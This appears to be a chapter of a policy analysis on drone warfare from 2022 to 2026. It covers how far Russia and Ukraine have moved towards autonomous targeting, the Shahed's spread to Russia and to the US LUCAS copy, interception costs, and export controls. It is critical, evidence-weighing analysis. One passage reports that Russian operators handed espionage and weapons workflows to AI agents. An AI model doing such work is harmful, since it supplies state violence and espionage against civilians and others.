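CSIS's paper of July 2026 gives two different accounts of how far Russia has got towards autonomy. It first says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The first statement's standard is a drone that receives a goal, plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds its target and decides how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. A drone could meet the Pentagon's definition but not the first standard, so both statements could be true. But the paper doesn't explain the difference, and it bases its recommendation that the United States hurry on the stronger claim.

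The best evidence came from the city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap winged drone, exploded near a gas station and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian investigators think no pilot was steering it. The drones in this series of attacks had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The data on them were unencrypted, so investigators could see the stored terrain images and the kinds of object the software was trained to attack.

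According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators directed the drone to a particular gas station and left it to choose its final target there. Its software could recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded without reaching a tank.

This evidence is much better than that for the Kargu-2 in Libya, where the UN panel published nothing about the drone's software settings, but it still has gaps. The lack of an antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone at the end, which is also true of many cruise missiles. The claim that the drone chose its target depends on Ukrainian descriptions of its code. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the hardware, but could not confirm what the software did. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage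 of two similar drones, but the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

Whether the drone counts as autonomous also depends on how its target was chosen. If the Russians chose one gas station and the software only chose which tank to hit, the Pentagon might call the drone semi-autonomous, because the station's tanks could count as a "specific target group" that a person had selected. If the software would have attacked any propane tank it recognised along the way, the drone was autonomous. Headlines calling it "fully autonomous" therefore go slightly beyond what investigators have shown.

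Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. According to Tu.no, she considers the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. In July, she and Matt Mande had said that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. If the chips were the best evidence in August, the July statement was too strong, unless "fielding" includes experiments.

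The most dramatic Ukrainian claim concerns a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten drones cut their own communications, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked in what the developers called "Terminator mode". The journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report, says that the drones killed two Russian soldiers and that the test was a one-off. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who may benefit from the publicity. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed his account.

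If the account is accurate, the developers turned the link off on purpose to find out what would happen. Jamming may have been why they built such a drone, but it didn't force them to turn the link off that day.

Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-held Crimea, according to Meduza. His statement is more convincing than more sensational claims because Ukraine officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and engage targets without people, so he had little obvious reason to invent the tests. Testing is different from fielding, but the difference is small when the test takes place over enemy positions with live explosives.

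Small Wars Journal also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. This can't be literally true, because terminal guidance uses AI in that stage. The rule may only mean that software must not decide to attack.

Reports about the Hornet, a Ukrainian attack drone, are much weaker evidence of drones selecting their own targets. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article, says that Hornets reportedly struck supply routes around Mariupol in June 2026 "without human intervention". The article gives no technical evidence, and its description of drones programmed to lock on to targets would also fit ordinary terminal guidance. It also overstates what the UN panel found about the Kargu-2 in Libya.

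Reports from autumn 2026 show no sudden change. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. Ukrainian officers still maintained that people decide when to use lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026), while developers said autonomous weapons were getting closer.

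Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Such a system may only help a drone navigate without satellites. Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, but does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so. Both armies have probably let software select targets in experimental attacks, but when they use AI on a large scale, the software still mostly follows a target that a person has chosen.

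### Delta and its Russian equivalents

The change also involves software on the ground. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, by CSIS's estimate, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types. Without a shared software system, units would jam their own drones, attack the same vehicle twice or shoot at each other's aircraft.

Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help soldiers in the Donbas region see what was in front of them. Developers added functions as units asked for them, including tools that keep drones out of each other's way, identify friendly forces and stream live video with AI analysis. Delta now combines data from drones, commercial satellites, microphones that detect aircraft, and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. The developers connected it to NATO's data links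 and a Polish artillery system only after it was working with the newer equipment.

Russia has followed a similar path. Besides Svod, its attempt to match Delta, it uses Glaz/Groza, software built by civilian developers and adopted by drone units. CSIS says Russia has effectively shelved a centralised command system it had worked on for 20 years. An army with a reputation for rigid control gave up its official programme for tools that front-line units found useful, which is strong evidence that combat changed its plans. It doesn't show that systems built from the bottom up are always better, because Delta's builders had few old systems to connect, an advantage that armies with decades of existing equipment lack.

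Delta lets a unit see a target, find the closest drone and attack more quickly, and a person can still approve each step. But the same network could send targets directly to drones that need no pilot, so autonomous drones would be more useful to an army that already has such software.

### New services and a market for hits

Both countries also created separate organisations for drones. Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces as a branch of the armed forces in 2024. That same year, Russia created Rubicon, a centre for drone units, development and training, and in 2025 it added its own unmanned systems branch. Rubicon's crews became known for attacking supply routes and hunting Ukrainian drone pilots. Losing pilots hurt Ukraine more than losing individual drones because good pilots are hard to replace.

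Stephen Peter Rosen argued that a military innovation needs a route to promotion for the people who practise it. A separate branch provides one. In June 2025 Ukraine gave command of its drone branch to Robert Brovdi, a businessman before the invasion who had built up a drone unit during the war. Rosen expected such a rise to take a generation in peacetime. Brovdi's took about three years because the war killed officers, created new units and quickly showed who was good at the work.

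Purchasing changed too. Under a Ukrainian scheme that became widely known in 2025, crews upload video of each hit, officials check it and the unit receives points. The unit can spend them on an online market run by Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, and the state pays the manufacturer. In the spring of 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and killing a soldier earned 6. That autumn the government doubled the points for a soldier to 12, when Russia was attacking more with small groups of infantry than with tanks. The state can therefore redirect thousands of crews by changing the point values of targets.

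The scheme sends drones to the units that make the best use of them, and makers learn from it what soldiers want. It also rewards whatever a camera can record. A crew that keeps a road open by frightening off attackers earns few points, and two crews may claim the same burning vehicle. A unit in a quiet sector will have few points when the enemy suddenly attacks there. Russia pays its soldiers cash bonuses for destroyed equipment, which also gives them a reason to want confirmed hits but has less influence on what the army buys.

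These changes are better evidence of the effect of combat than most of what armies did after the wars of 1904 to 1991. The new organisations came after the war began and dealt with problems it had exposed, and their users could say within weeks whether they worked. The evidence applies only to the belligerents, though, because a state at peace has no confirmed hits to pay for.

### Foreign firms and combat footage

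In July 2025 Ukraine opened a programme called Test in Ukraine, which invites foreign manufacturers to try their products in combat. According to Ruzic, Brave1 can move a promising product into combat use within weeks, and firms including the German drone maker Quantum Systems and the American software company Palantir have used its system. German contractors send software updates straight to the front in response to what happens there. Britain's drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, called Ukraine "a laboratory for war" and argued that procurement should take two years instead of six.

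The companies can test their systems against a real enemy, and Ukraine gets equipment, money and engineers. Neither the companies nor Ukraine are neutral judges of the results, since a company can advertise a success and keep quiet about a failure, and Ukraine has reasons to praise the suppliers it depends on.

Developers can also use video from these flights to train software to recognise a tank under a net, in snow or half hidden in trees. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored two million hours of it since 2022.

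Much of the two million hours of footage shows empty fields, and somebody has to label the useful parts. Footage sent by radio also stops when a jammer cuts the link, so the collection will contain fewer of the final seconds in which software would have to take over. Recordings stored on the drone could fill that gap, but the drone usually explodes and destroys them.

Russia appears to be gathering data more directly. Kryzhanivska reports that it has recently sent dozens of jet-powered attack drones against Ukraine by day, although they are more effective at night. Analysts think the purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If they are right, Russia is accepting less effective attacks now to get images taken in good light. But the analysts are inferring this motive from Russia's behaviour, and the daytime raids may have other purposes, such as exhausting air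 defences.

Russian developers have also begun to use commercial AI for programming. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that Russian operators were handing entire espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents. This could ease the shortage of skilled programmers, which is one of the limits on small developers. They would still need footage and flight trials, which remain harder to obtain for a team without access to a war.

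### Whether scarcity speeds adaptation

Ruzic uses the Lancet to argue that scarcity helped Russia adapt. In this account, sanctions and limited resources forced ZALA to accept technical risk, build cheaply and learn from each strike. When operators found that the Lancet had too little range or too small a warhead, the engineers responded within weeks. Western armies had more money and spent years on requirements, reviews and tests, and their equipment was out of date when it arrived. Ruzic estimates that an adversary adapts in six to 18 months, while a typical Western programme takes five to ten years.

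That comparison is unfair because it sets improvements to an existing munition against the whole development of a new weapon. A fair comparison would be between two upgrades, or two new weapons from first idea to first use. The German software updates suggest that Western firms can also move quickly when working on a product already in combat.

The Lancet data don't show that scarcity made development faster. It sped up after 2022, when sanctions became much tighter, but Russia also began a huge war then, and ZALA started receiving combat results constantly. Either change could explain the faster work. The strike figures cover the Lancet's cost and claimed success, but not how fast it improved, and they include no similar weapon from a richer maker for comparison. Ruzic acknowledges that Russian secrecy limits what outsiders can verify about failure rates.

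Russia was also less short of advanced parts than the argument requires. Nvidia's Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, and the company says it cannot track every resale. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, with markings that dated it to March 2025, long after the export restrictions began. By Ruzic's own account, the restrictions disrupted production and lowered quality where they worked.

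Ruzic also qualifies the argument in ways that leave scarcity explaining little. In Ruzic's account, scarcity helps an army only when it pushes the army towards speed and low cost, and can weaken one that loses access to essential technology or skilled people. Ruzic sees China as combining the same fast methods with plentiful resources, so a country need not be poor to adopt them. Ukraine, which Ruzic calls the fastest adapter of all, received large amounts of foreign money and equipment, and Ruzic attributes its speed to the threat to its existence.

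A simpler explanation, which fits these cases better, is that armies adapt quickly when their engineers get prompt news from the front, their commanders tolerate failures and the enemy punishes delay. Shortage may make commanders more tolerant of failure, because an army without an expensive weapon has less to lose by trying a cheap one, but it doesn't create the other two conditions. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare makers with similar access to the front but very different budgets. Ukraine's mixture of volunteer workshops, start-ups and large foreign companies might eventually allow this comparison.

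## From 2022 to 2026: how the Shahed drone was copied, and what else spread from the battlefield

While both armies in Ukraine were adding software to small drones, a much simpler weapon, the Iranian Shahed-136, was spreading further. It is a one-way attack drone, a cheap propeller aircraft that flies to a target and explodes. According to US Army figures cited in Altman's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026), the basic model has a 50-horsepower engine, a top speed of about 185 kilometres an hour, a range of about 2,000 kilometres and a 40-kilogram warhead. The design goes back to an Israeli concept with German roots.

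Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen fired Iranian one-way attack drones during the Red Sea conflict. By March 2026, Russia was building Iran's Shahed drone in enormous numbers, and the United States had built its own copy and used it against Iran.

### Russia buys the drone, then the means to build it

Russia ran short of drones soon after it invaded Ukraine, and its officials visited Iran several times in 2022 to inspect the Shaheds. The first Shaheds reportedly reached Russia by August, according to CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*. By November the two governments had secretly agreed to set up a drone plant in Russia. They put it in the Alabuga special economic zone, an industrial park in Tatarstan at least 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

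In *Alabuga Drone Plant*, Seltzer and Caves (2024) liken the original agreement to a franchise. Iran shipped disassembled drones, which Russian workers put together and renamed Geran-2. The plant would next make its own airframes while still using Iranian components, and eventually make as much of the drone as it could in Russia. Moscow reportedly paid $1.7 billion, partly in gold bars. In March 2023 Alabuga sent employees and students to Iran to learn to make airframes, and by June the plant was producing drones.

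The contract called for 6,000 drones by September 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the plant had already supplied about 4,500 by April 2024 and was making almost 20 each working day, twice the rate it had promised. By early 2026 output was reportedly above 5,500 a month.

These estimates are rough. According to Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran*, the same institute thought in mid-2025 that the plant was probably making about 18,540 Shaheds a year. That is less than a third of the later rate. Output may have grown quickly, or some counts may include unarmed decoys. CSIS could see in satellite photographs that the site had expanded from two unfinished buildings in late 2021 to as many as 116, but the photographs can't show which explanation is right. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia planned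 to make 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026).

The $1.7 billion comes to about $283,000 per drone if spread over the first 6,000, far more than the $80,000 that RUSI, a British think tank, estimated in 2024 for building one in Russia. It comes to about $26,000 if spread over a year's output at 5,500 a month. Buying a production line therefore makes sense for a state that expects a long war and can use the drones in huge numbers, while a small buyer would do better to order finished ones.

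### The American copy

The United States copied the Shahed without Iran's help. An American official told Altman in December 2025 that the military "got hold of an Iranian Shahed" and reverse-engineered it. FlightGlobal says Ukrainian forces had reportedly recovered the drone. The Arizona firm SpektreWorks built the resulting drone, LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), which began as a training target that imitated the Shahed. In December 2025 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that it had a squadron of LUCAS drones in the region. It first used them in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran.

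Central Command says each LUCAS drone costs about $35,000, while a Pentagon fact sheet gives a range of $10,000 to $55,000. LUCAS can fly 804 kilometres, about two-fifths as far as the Shahed. A closely related target drone from SpektreWorks can carry 18 kilograms, less than half the weight of the Shahed's warhead, though LUCAS may carry more.

The US copy of the Shahed is unusually clear evidence of a demonstration effect. In August 2025 the US Air Force asked manufacturers for a drone "representative of the Shahed-136", with a similar shape, performance and payload. A general trend in technology would not have led it to ask for that particular aircraft. However, the Air Force wanted the drone as a realistic target, and the decision to use the copy as a weapon may have had other causes. TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities*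 suggests that Israel's use of similar weapons against Iran in June 2025 was part of the reason.

The United States was also slow, with more than three years passing between Russia's first Shaheds and the American squadron. Russia had launched about 8,060 of the drones by September 2024, so wreckage was plentiful, and the airframe is simple. The delay therefore probably had more to do with American priorities than with difficulty in copying the drone.

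### How autonomous these drones are

The crew of a basic Shahed enter the coordinates of a fixed target before launch. The drone flies there using satellite navigation and measurements of its own movements, and it can't detect whether the target is still there. Nobody steers it in flight, but it is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition because a person has chosen the target.

Central Command says that LUCAS is "designed to operate autonomously". Good Morning America explained that this can mean simply that nobody has to intervene after a person has selected the target. Under Directive 3000.09, however, such a weapon is semi-autonomous. Much of the public discussion of autonomous drones in the Iran war uses "autonomous" in this looser sense.

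Photographs show two versions of LUCAS. One seems to be for fixed targets. The other has a nose camera and a satellite link, so a distant operator can redirect it or attack a moving target. According to TWZ, one such drone could relay commands by ordinary radio to several cheaper ones nearby. Russia has been making similar changes to its Gerans, and pilots now control some of them through radio links or mobile-phone networks. The original design was useless against moving targets, and these changes address that by giving people more control over the drone after launch.

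In May 2026 the software company Shield AI announced a contract to put its Hivemind program on LUCAS, so that groups of drones could coordinate and manoeuvre without human intervention. Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* (2026) reports that a single operator would still control any decision to strike. Iran's newer Shahed-238 has a jet engine and can carry radar or infrared guidance, which could steer it to a target without exact coordinates. But accounts of the war's first week describe no strike in which a Shahed or a LUCAS chose its own target. The war provided evidence about the use of cheap drones in large numbers, but very little about autonomous targeting.

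### Iran's campaign in the Gulf

Iran responded to the American and Israeli attack by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states and the American bases there. From 1 to 8 March, the United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* puts this at about 55% of everything recorded in the region, which implies a regional total of roughly 3,000 drones and missiles. Drones made up 71% of that regional total. Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, then between 190 and 392 weapons a day.

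CSIS calls all of these "strikes", but the Emirati figures count what air defences detected, including weapons they shot down. Altman attributes the deaths of six American soldiers to Shaheds. A Central Command official told Defense One that a few had reached the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain and caused minimal damage. In Kuwait, air-defence crews mistook three American F-15E fighters for enemy aircraft and shot them down, which CSIS links to the crowded sky.

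CSIS concludes that drones have become "central instruments of modern air campaigns". The numbers support this for Iran, which needed a way to keep attacking every day while under heavy bombardment. But missiles made up 68% of the weapons aimed at Qatar, and CSIS suggests that Iran chose them where it wanted speed or greater certainty of a hit. The drones' contribution to the ceasefire of 8 April is also hard to judge, because Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

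### What is not known about LUCAS

Central Command has not disclosed how many LUCAS drones it fired in the opening strikes, what their targets were or whether they hit them. One official said the squadron "could be 100 or 2,000" drones. On 5 March a reporter asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, how effective the drones had been, and he replied "indispensable". Asked about the targets, he said "Good ones" (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As “Indispensable” By U.S. Admiral*).

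In April Cooper said that "hundreds" of American drones had taken part in the war. The figure included drones of every kind, on land, at sea and in the air (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war*, 2026). A spokesman confirmed that LUCAS had taken part in another attack that week but again gave no numbers.

Video from Iraq appears to show a LUCAS that came down largely intact, so at least one probably failed. In July, Central Command announced further attacks on Iran with one-way air and sea drones. Prentis (2026) covers the announcement in *The American Shahed*, under a headline describing this as the first such use, though LUCAS had debuted in February. Iran says it shot down one LUCAS in July and another over the port of Bandar Abbas in October. The United States had not confirmed the October loss when DeCamp (2026) reported the claim in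 *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*. Press TV's *Iranian Army shoots down US LUCAS drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a third claim, from 23 November. Even if all three claims are true, the loss rate is unknown outside the American government, because nobody else knows how many drones flew.

The opening strikes also included many Tomahawk cruise missiles, so a photograph of a ruined building would not show which weapon hit it. TWZ argued before the war that Iran lacked the radar aircraft and networked defences that had helped the United States and Israel shoot down Iranian drones. Success against Iran would therefore be weak evidence of how LUCAS would perform against China or Russia.

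By 17 March, less than three weeks after the first use, the Pentagon was nonetheless planning to mass-produce LUCAS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reported that in November the robotics company Machina received $9 million to prove that its robots could build the drones at remote locations. Officials may have seen secret data that justified the decision, but the drones' $35,000 price and a shortage of missiles would have been reason enough to buy more, even if the results were mediocre.

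### What it costs to stop a raid

Suppose an attacker sends 200 drones at $35,000 each, $7 million in total, and the defender shoots down 180 of them. The defender's cost depends almost entirely on which weapon it fires. CSIS prices a Patriot missile at around $4 million, and FlightGlobal says Patriot's PAC-3 missile can cost up to $7 million. CSIS prices a Ukrainian interceptor drone, which chases and destroys the attacking drone, at $2,000 to $4,000. The table assumes the defender fires 1.5 missiles or two cheaper weapons for each drone it shoots down.

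| Defender's weapon | Number used | Total cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile at $7 million | 270 | $1,890 million | 270 |
| Patriot missile at $4 million | 270 | $1,080 million | 154 |
| Interceptor drone at $4,000 | 360 | $1.44 million | 0.21 |
| Interceptor drone at $2,000 | 360 | $0.72 million | 0.10 |

A defender using Patriots pays at least 154 times as much as the attacker, while one using $4,000 interceptor drones pays about a fifth as much as the attacker. Two interceptors per attacking drone is a reasonable assumption, since Ukrainian officials say that more than 60% of interceptors succeed, and a 60% success rate would mean about 1.7 interceptors on average for each drone shot down.

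Patriots account for most of the cost even if the defender seldom uses them. If interceptor drones stop 162 of the 180 and Patriots stop the other 18, the defense costs about $109 million, nearly 16 times what the raid cost. Patriot missiles are also scarce. The 270 in the example equal almost half of the roughly 600 PAC-3s the manufacturer delivers each year.

Firing can make sense even when the ratio is above one. Using 1.5 Patriots costs $6 million, which is worth paying if the drone would otherwise destroy a $50 million radar. The table also leaves out the damage from the 20 drones that get through, and the cost of radars, crews and training. Cheap interceptors have to be near the drone's route, so a large country needs many teams.

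The attacker's drones may be getting more expensive too. In March Cooper said American forces were now shooting down $100,000 drones with $10,000 weapons. If the 200 drones cost $100,000 each, the raid costs $20 million and the defender's ratio with $4 million Patriots falls to 54. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that two months later Cooper told Congress Iran's cheap drones were a thing of the past, because the new ones had jet engines, advanced sensors and electronic warfare equipment. Cooper had an interest in showing that his command had solved the cost problem. Faster drones may also be harder for cheap interceptors to catch, which would raise the defender's costs too.

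### Who gains from copying

Copying the Shahed is most useful against an enemy that has only expensive missiles to stop it, which was roughly the Gulf states' position in March 2026. The advantage shrinks as defenders copy the cheap interceptor, so a state that adopts the drone late may face enemies who are ready for it. By Jervis's reasoning, a race between cheap drones and Patriots has no natural end, but one between cheap drones and cheap interceptors can stabilize.

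But Ukraine's defence against the Shahed is harder to copy than the drone itself. A Shahed needs a launcher and a set of coordinates. CSIS notes that Ukraine's interceptors depend on trained crews, radars, microphones and software such as Delta working together, and the United States would need all of these as well as the interceptors. Copying is therefore likely to help attackers more than defenders for some years.

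Rich states also gain, even though the design came from a poor one. A Tomahawk costs $2 million to $2.5 million, as much as 57 to 71 LUCAS drones. LUCAS is slower and has a much smaller warhead, so it can't replace a Tomahawk against a bunker. But it can save missiles for targets that need them, and it can make an enemy use up its own expensive missiles.

### Sale, licence and capture

A sale is the fastest way for a weapon to spread, but the buyer depends on the seller for more. Russia first bought finished Shaheds from Iran, and it may since have started sending drones back. CSIS reports that debris and video from the Emirates point to a Geran-2 made at the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, with a Russian navigation system that resists jamming. Sawatsky, Harvey and Berman (2026), in *Russia Policy Monitor No. 2729*, also say that Iran has reportedly received Russian drones based on Iranian designs.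 If so, Iran got back an improved version of a weapon it had sold less than four years earlier. The debris is evidence of only one drone, so it does not show that Russia has made large deliveries.

Ukrainian officials say the country made over 100,000 interceptors in 2025. In early March 2026 the Pentagon and at least one Gulf state were reportedly in talks to buy some, and President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested trading Ukrainian technology and know-how for advanced American air defences. Ukraine has to weigh such exports against its own needs, because Russia was launching more than 6,000 drones a month by the second half of 2025, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Sanction Circumvention, Increased Production, Expanded and Militarised Facilities and More Foreign Labour* (2026).

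Licensed production takes longer to set up than a sale but is much harder to reverse. Once Alabuga could make its own airframes and most components, Iran could no longer stop the programme by withholding deliveries. China may be doing something similar with the Garpiya, a long-range attack drone that reportedly resembles the Shahed. The US Treasury says the Garpiya is designed and produced in China in coordination with Kupol.

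A country can copy a captured drone without any agreement, as LUCAS shows. The LUCAS found in Iraq still had its satellite link attached by a cable, so whoever recovered the drone could study the link too. But wreckage provides only the hardware. A satellite terminal is useless without access to the network, and a drone's shape doesn't reveal how its owners plan a raid.

### Parts, software and people

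The Shahed is cheap partly because it uses mass-produced civilian parts. In 2023 companies in the Alabuga zone imported aircraft engines, ball bearings, cameras, computers and telephone sets, mostly from China, Turkey and several Western countries. Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components* reports the view of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russia still depends on Chinese supplies. Iran has had to smuggle in navigation sensors and satellite receivers. A country with the complete design can therefore still depend on foreign firms for parts.

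Iran gave Russia drawings, software and production technology, according to Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*. Combat data also seems to flow back. CSIS says Iran and North Korea are drawing lessons for their own designs by observing what gets past Ukraine's air defences. This is plausible, since Russia has launched thousands of drones against constantly changing defences, but outsiders can't see what information the governments exchange.

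People carry knowledge that drawings leave out, such as how to keep a production line running. Alabuga employs Russian students as young as 15 and women aged 16 to 22 from Africa, Latin America and Asia, whom recruiters attract with offers of service jobs. Victor Cha and Joseph Kim cite a Ukrainian estimate of up to 12,000 North Korean workers at the site, according to The Insider's summary of their report, *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026). The North Korean government takes 70 to 90% of these workers' pay.

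Cha and Kim expect North Korean technicians to return from a Russian mass-production line with "invaluable lessons", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026). 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025) makes a similar argument and notes that in November 2024 Kim Jong Un ordered more production of North Korea's own "suicide drones".

Reports of how many North Koreans make drones in Russia are hard to reconcile. The Insider says an international sanctions-monitoring team found as many as 25,000 North Koreans in Russian drone production. The Korea Times says the same team estimated 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean workers in all of Russia, only some of whom made drones. Both could be right only if most of these workers made drones or if their number has since grown. A Russian court case provides firmer evidence, though of a single worker.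 *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026) describes a North Korean's conviction for using a stolen credit card, which revealed that the defendant worked at the drone plant. How much such workers learn depends on their jobs, and someone who fits wings will know little about the navigation software.

### Armed groups and cartels

Armed groups mostly get advanced drones from a sponsor. Binnie describes a video in the name of the Iraqi group Abu al-Hashim al-Iraqi that shows an Iranian Hadid-110 attack drone before launch. The group claimed to have fired it and other drones at Kuwait on 9 April, a day after the ceasefire between Iran and the United States. A state can thus continue a war through an ally and deny responsibility, but the ally still relies on the state for supplies.

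Mexican drug cartels have no such sponsor and use modified commercial drones. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of five cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion, its unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones.

The biggest proportional rise in cartel drone attacks came before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the reports about training date from 2025, so cartels had clearly already learned to attack with drones on their own or from other sources. Training in Ukraine could still make them more skilled, especially at evading jammers. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that "what has transferred so far is human skill, not AI knowledge".

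### Why autonomy has spread more slowly

The same distinction applies to states. Russia acquired the Shahed's airframe, engine and navigation from Iran, but it developed the target-recognition software for drones such as the V2U separately, using foreign computer chips. The United States copied the Shahed's shape for its LUCAS drone but used American software. Copying the Shahed didn't give either country an autonomous weapon, because the basic Shahed isn't one.

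Autonomy could spread faster in the future because software is easy to copy, as Altmann and Sauer pointed out. Tens of thousands of Shahed-type drones could then be upgraded with better software. But each drone would also need a suitable camera and computer, and someone would have to retrain the software for each new setting. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) attributes Russia's progress mainly to the combination of training, technology and partnerships. A partner that receives only the technology may benefit much less.

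### What export controls can and cannot stop

Governments acted late against Alabuga. The plant was producing drones by June 2023, but the United States and the European Union only began to sanction connected companies that December. Britain followed in February 2024 and Japan in June. In early 2024 the plant made almost 20 drones each working day, or a little over 400 a month. If the later reports are right, output has since grown more than twelvefold despite the sanctions.

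The controls may still have had some effect. They can block direct sales, freeze assets and deter banks that need access to US dollars. As sanctions tightened, a Russian importer brought in more of its Taiwanese machine tools through China and Turkey, which probably made them more expensive and slower to arrive. Russia might have built even more drones without the sanctions, but nobody has measured how many more.

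Export controls work best on goods that few companies make and that a factory must keep buying, such as precision machine tools and specialised electronics. They work poorly on ball bearings and telephone parts, which have countless civilian buyers. They also can't take back drawings or skills that have already been shared, and they don't apply to drones captured in battle. Russia has registered North Korean workers as students to get around sanctions on their labour.

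Seltzer and Caves recommend pressing the countries that the parts pass through and making exporters check who their customers really are. They saw the Garpiya as a chance to act sooner than governments had at Alabuga. The advice is sensible, but it requires leverage over the supplier. After the dispute over China's Harpy drones, the United States could make Israel consult it about arms sales because Israel depended on American aid. It has no comparable leverage over China, and the heavy sanctions already on Iran did not stop it from selling Russia the Shahed.

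## From 2023 to 2026: how states outside the war in Ukraine changed doctrine and purchases

From 2023 the Pentagon started a series of programmes for cheap drones and autonomous weapons, of which the American copy of the Shahed was a small part. China, Taiwan and several European states revised their own plans in the same period. Most of the evidence from these years comes from speeches, policy documents and budgets, which show what officials intend and what legislatures will pay for. There is less evidence of trained and equipped units, which would show that an army has actually changed.

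### Replicator and the drone orders of 2025

Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. She wanted the armed forces to have several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. Hicks mentioned Ukraine, but her aim was to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people.

The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years on its Replicator programme. One of the first weapons it chose was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition the United States had already sent to Ukraine. The Switchblade is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because an operator picks its target. When the deadline passed in August 2025, the armed forces had reportedly received hundreds of systems, not thousands. The war probably had more influence on which weapons the programme bought than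 on the decision to start it.

The war in Ukraine had more influence on the American directives of 2025. In June President Trump signed an executive order to expand American drone production, and in July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in which he attributed most of that year's casualties in Ukraine to drones. He allowed colonels and navy captains to buy small drones themselves and told the services to treat the drones as consumables, like ammunition, instead of as aircraft. He wanted every squad to have expendable drones by the end of September 2026.

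The idea of treating a drone as ammunition came from the fighting. American rules were developed for aircraft that a unit keeps for decades and must account for individually, and they make little sense for a machine that survives a few flights. Treating drones as ammunition is better evidence of a demonstration effect than the reference to casualties, which any official asking for drones could have added.

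In December 2025 the Pentagon followed with a plan to spend about $1 billion on several hundred thousand small attack drones. It would buy them in rounds, with makers competing in trials. The purchase might last only a month or two at Ukraine's rate of use, although the factories it pays for could matter more than the drones.

### The request for $54 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work in 2025, had $225 million. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested roughly $54 billion for the group, about 240 times as much. The request equals 5% of the $1.07 trillion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's defence bill.

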